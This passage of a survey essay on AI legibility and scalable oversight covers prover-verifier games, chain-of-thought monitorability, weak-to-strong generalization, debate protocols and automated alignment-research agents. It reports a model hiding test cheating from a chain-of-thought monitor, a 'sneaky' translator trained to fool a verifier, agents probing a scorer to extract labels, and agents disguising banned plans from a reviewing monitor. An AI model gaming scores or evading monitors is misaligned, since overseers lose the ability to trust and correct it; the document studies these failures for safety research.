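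There is only limited evidence that the translations became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee ran no human tests. In the samples they examined, the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a preliminary experiment with a smaller verifier brought little visible improvement.

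One of their samples shows why human tests are needed. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total, 168. Before training, the translator calculated 126 for the second day and then added 42. By round 8, it calculated the 126 and gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round also calculated the 126, but gave that as the answer. Because the two solutions contain the same calculations, a reader has to do the missing addition to know which answer is right.

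The reward rule may also discourage the translator from exposing the solver's errors. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses 2 points if it scores at or below the average for its batch. If it scores above average, it loses only its margin over the average, which is always less than 2 in batches of four. The translator can therefore lose more points by making an error obvious to the verifier than by making it look plausible.

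"Faithful" means only that the translation has the same final answer as the solver. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on it. A solver could guess that Shawna's father is 45, and the translator could supply 3 × 3 and 5 × 9 afterward. This is harmless for a math problem but matters more when people need to know why a system made a choice. For example, a solver could choose a piece of code because the tests wouldn't catch its flaws, and the translator could then write a convincing justification for it.

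### Pressure on the chain of thought

Kirchner and colleagues had another reason to keep the working separate from the explanation. They worried that training pressure on a chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intent. Reading the chain of thought can reveal a plan to misbehave, but only if the text reflects what the model goes on to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn that this link may be fragile. Training the text directly may make it less faithful, and training can also affect the text indirectly when the reward doesn't depend on it. Heavy training on outcomes may also remove any reward for legible text.

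A separate translator therefore solves only part of the problem. It removes the need to reward the solver for clear working, but the solver still trains only for correct answers, which is how the 2024 comparison model became unintelligible. People could get a clear justification but no readable record of how the solver reached its answer.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) suggest a less direct way to keep a model's chain of thought informative. They started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while keeping the cheating out of its chain of thought. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. They then rewarded chains of thought that carried more information about the output, while discouraging changes in what a given chain of thought led the model to do. The monitor gave no feedback during this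 training, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

Afterward, the model cheated on about 27 percent of problems instead of 86 percent. The monitor caught only about 37 percent of the remaining cases, with few false alarms. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

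## Legibility in scalable oversight and automated alignment research

The prover-verifier game was part of a larger plan for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI set out the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). A new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then run it at vast scale to align more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it.

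An automated alignment researcher would do work that people struggle to evaluate, so OpenAI named two ways to train it. OpenAI could use other AI systems to help people judge the work, or study how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise. In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the alignment problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. An automated researcher whose results were correct but unreadable would not meet that condition.

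### Two answers to a weak supervisor

Legibility training changes what the strong model writes so that a weak judge can assess it. Weak-to-strong generalization instead tries to change what the strong model learns from the weak judge's flawed labels. Kirchner worked on both, and was a primary author on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023).

They trained a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They separately trained the large model on correct labels to find out the best it could do. They hoped the large model already knew enough about the task for flawed labels to bring that knowledge out.

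Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the large model is right 90 percent of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75 percent with the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one.

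When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, they typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80 percent after adding a training term that encourages confident predictions. Results were much worse when the models predicted which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers align assistants, and no method worked in every setting.

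Even with a PGR of 0.8, the large model in the example would reach only 84 percent accuracy, and the method doesn't help a person find the 16 wrong answers in every 100. A person can at least check a legible answer on its own. But weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require anyone to put reasons into words, so it could apply to tasks such as recognizing faces, where legibility helps little.

The two approaches also depend on each other. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main theoretical limits to the weak model and the training objective, and concludes that the weak model needs to give good labels and have well-calibrated confidence. A supervisor who could follow the strong model's reasoning would presumably give better labels. Legibility training needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on a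 wide range of such problems would keep writing checkable solutions when no answer is known, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

### Debate and critique

In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's work. Both help the judge evaluate the specific case, whereas the prover-verifier game uses an adversary only in training, so the reader later sees a single solution with no other model pointing out its flaws. For the incorrect solution that gives the age of Shawna's father as 75, a debate opponent could point to the multiplication 3 × 5 and to the statement that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. The judge would then only have to compare the two, while someone reading the solution alone would have to find the mismatch first.

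Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is closer to consultancy, where the judge hears one adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise. They cite evidence that human judges do better with debate than with consultancy, and an earlier experiment in which debate did not help judges who were short of time. That research mostly used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not, so it is less informative about judges who have all the information but less ability, which is the case legibility training is for.

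### Answers with no short argument

All these methods need a correct answer to come with an argument that a weak judge can follow, and some correct answers may not have a short one. Suppose a chess program reports that White can force a win in 40 moves. This may be true, but a full justification has to cover every reply Black could make, which would make it too long for anyone to read. Clearer writing wouldn't shorten it much. The prover-verifier game resembles NP, where every correct answer has a reasonably short proof, and claims like this one seem to fall outside NP.

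Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the prover and verifier interact over several rounds. In debate, for example, an opponent chooses Black's best reply, the program answers it, and the judge needs to look at only one line of play. The original 2018 paper on debate proves that a limited judge can settle very hard problems this way, but the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

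Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent can't tell which one is false, even when both know that one must be. This obfuscated arguments problem has come up in experiments as well as in theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around it. The opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a subclaim where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the argument is so tangled that neither side can find a fault, the opponent wins.

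The protocol requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. It rejects a true claim if every efficient way to break it down is unstable. Three of the co-authors later found an error in the main theorem and corrected it by redefining stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules and a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question and not just on average. In an example based on one in the paper, one model, Alice, defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. She says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false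 one. Alice then has to defend that claim with subclaims, and so on until a person can judge what is left.

With three such levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each run, so about 300 runs would give him a 99 percent chance of catching it. The full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, she would lose her majority if a single claim were false, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can therefore also win under the rules by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

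Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only ask for human judgments, without exploiting any structure in them. So the objection still holds in a narrower form. Multi-round protocols help with claims that have plenty of overlapping support, but a conventional mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, because one false step invalidates it. This kind of debate would work badly for the Riemann proof, which needed a mechanical checker.

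A debate may also leave the whole answer as hard to understand as before, because the judge rules on only one small claim and relies on the rules of the debate for everything else. The guarantees for debate are theorems that treat human judgment as an oracle with a fixed answer to every small question, which does not describe contractors with 45 seconds and no calculator.

### Agents that find their own methods

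By 2026, Kirchner and Leike were at Anthropic and had a working version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had planned, at least for one kind of problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), which both men co-authored, describes how a team of nine Claude agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a model with half a billion. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

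Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data was used both to choose the winning method and to score it, which tends to inflate its score.

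Some agents exploited the scoring by changing their prediction for one example and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. When they did so, the best method also worked on math and code, but another worked only on math. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw a good enough signal from the larger model, so this result doesn't show that the idea can't work at that scale.

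Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas so far simple and intuitive, though they call one alien, a method that keeps the training examples whose weak labels best fit the patterns inside the strong model. They write that they can understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than it would take to invent them. But they expect the agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if they are rewarded only for outcomes, and they suggest adding legibility training.

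This applies the 2024 argument about math solutions to research, but so far it is an untested suggestion. In principle, researchers could reward an agent in the helpful role for a convincing account of a method that holds up on new data, and in the sneaky role for a convincing account of one that doesn't. However, grading a math solution only requires a quick comparison with an answer key, while each training run in this study took up to two hours.

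### A paper before the results

In August, Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner sought legibility through procedure instead, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for training methods that would make small models less prone to ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents because they could refine their ideas over about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not refine theirs.

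Before training anything, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" on its method, covering the motivation, related work, training objective and data. The system then froze the text and published it next to the result, so the agent could not adjust its reasons to fit what happened. This addresses a weakness of the translator proposal, where a second model can supply a justification after the fact. One monitoring model read the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper omitted anything a reader would need to repeat the run.

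These checks make the mini-paper a faithful and fairly complete record of the method. They don't show that a person could read it and spot a flaw in the idea, and Chen and colleagues report no test with human readers. One pair of examples suggests that such a test is needed. The best human idea and the best agent method for deception share a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The human title begins "Consistency training for honesty under pressure," while the agent called its version "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing."

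The agents also adapted some of their writing to the monitors. A separate check after the runs, which included the agents' chains of thought, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In eight of these, an agent had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. One noted that it could defend a training example as "a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the disguised plans reached the top three on its leaderboard. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only cheating the monitor caught.

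The two studies found different trends in how complex methods became as agents searched, but the results don't really conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measured complexity differently. In April, complexity rose early and then leveled off while scores kept improving. The researchers measured it from the code, using its length and Claude's rating of its complexity. In August, complexity rose throughout the search for all ten failures. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the mini-papers for complexity from 1 to 100, largely by how many interacting parts a method had.

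A method with many parts gives a reader more to check, though it isn't necessarily illegible. In the August study, more complex methods scored higher mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. If that holds more generally, asking agents for simpler methods might reduce performance only slightly, and the legibility tax on this kind of research would be small.

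### When there is no answer key

Both studies had a score to aim for. Much of alignment research doesn't, and neither does good writing. Kirchner's solo essay *On Slop* (2026) is about how to stop AI from writing bad prose, and he does not present it as an argument about legibility. But he ran into the problem that the judge may reward the wrong thing, which legibility training would also face without ground truth.

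Kirchner had a model write five versions of a paragraph from one of his posts and had a model grader pick the best. He thought the winner was worse than the original. He suggests that the grader had learned from the same style it was supposed to filter out, so it rated that style as good writing.

He did better with narrower judges. A simple program counted telltale features of AI prose, and each model on a panel looked for one kind of faulty reasoning. A writing model revised the sentences they flagged, and the system threw out any edit that raised the count. In a blind test on 40 other paragraphs, Kirchner clearly preferred the results to a single rewrite by a leading model and liked them about as often as the human originals. He was the only judge, so this is mainly evidence about his taste. He concludes that such tasks are manageable, but that errors are hard to catch when evaluation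 is difficult and could be catastrophic in alignment work. He therefore gives high priority to finding better ways to supervise such tasks.

Research proposals clearly show the need for legibility. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Most models scored close to chance, with a margin of error of about 10 points, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents. Training an agent to write proposals that such a verifier accepts would probably teach it to satisfy the verifier rather than write good proposals.

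People are not very reliable judges here either. Their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Afterward, it reached 68 percent for judgments they felt strongly about, and 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. Some of the early disagreements happened because someone had misread a proposal, which clearer writing could prevent. Others were about whether a technique would work, and researchers can disagree about that even when they understand the proposal.
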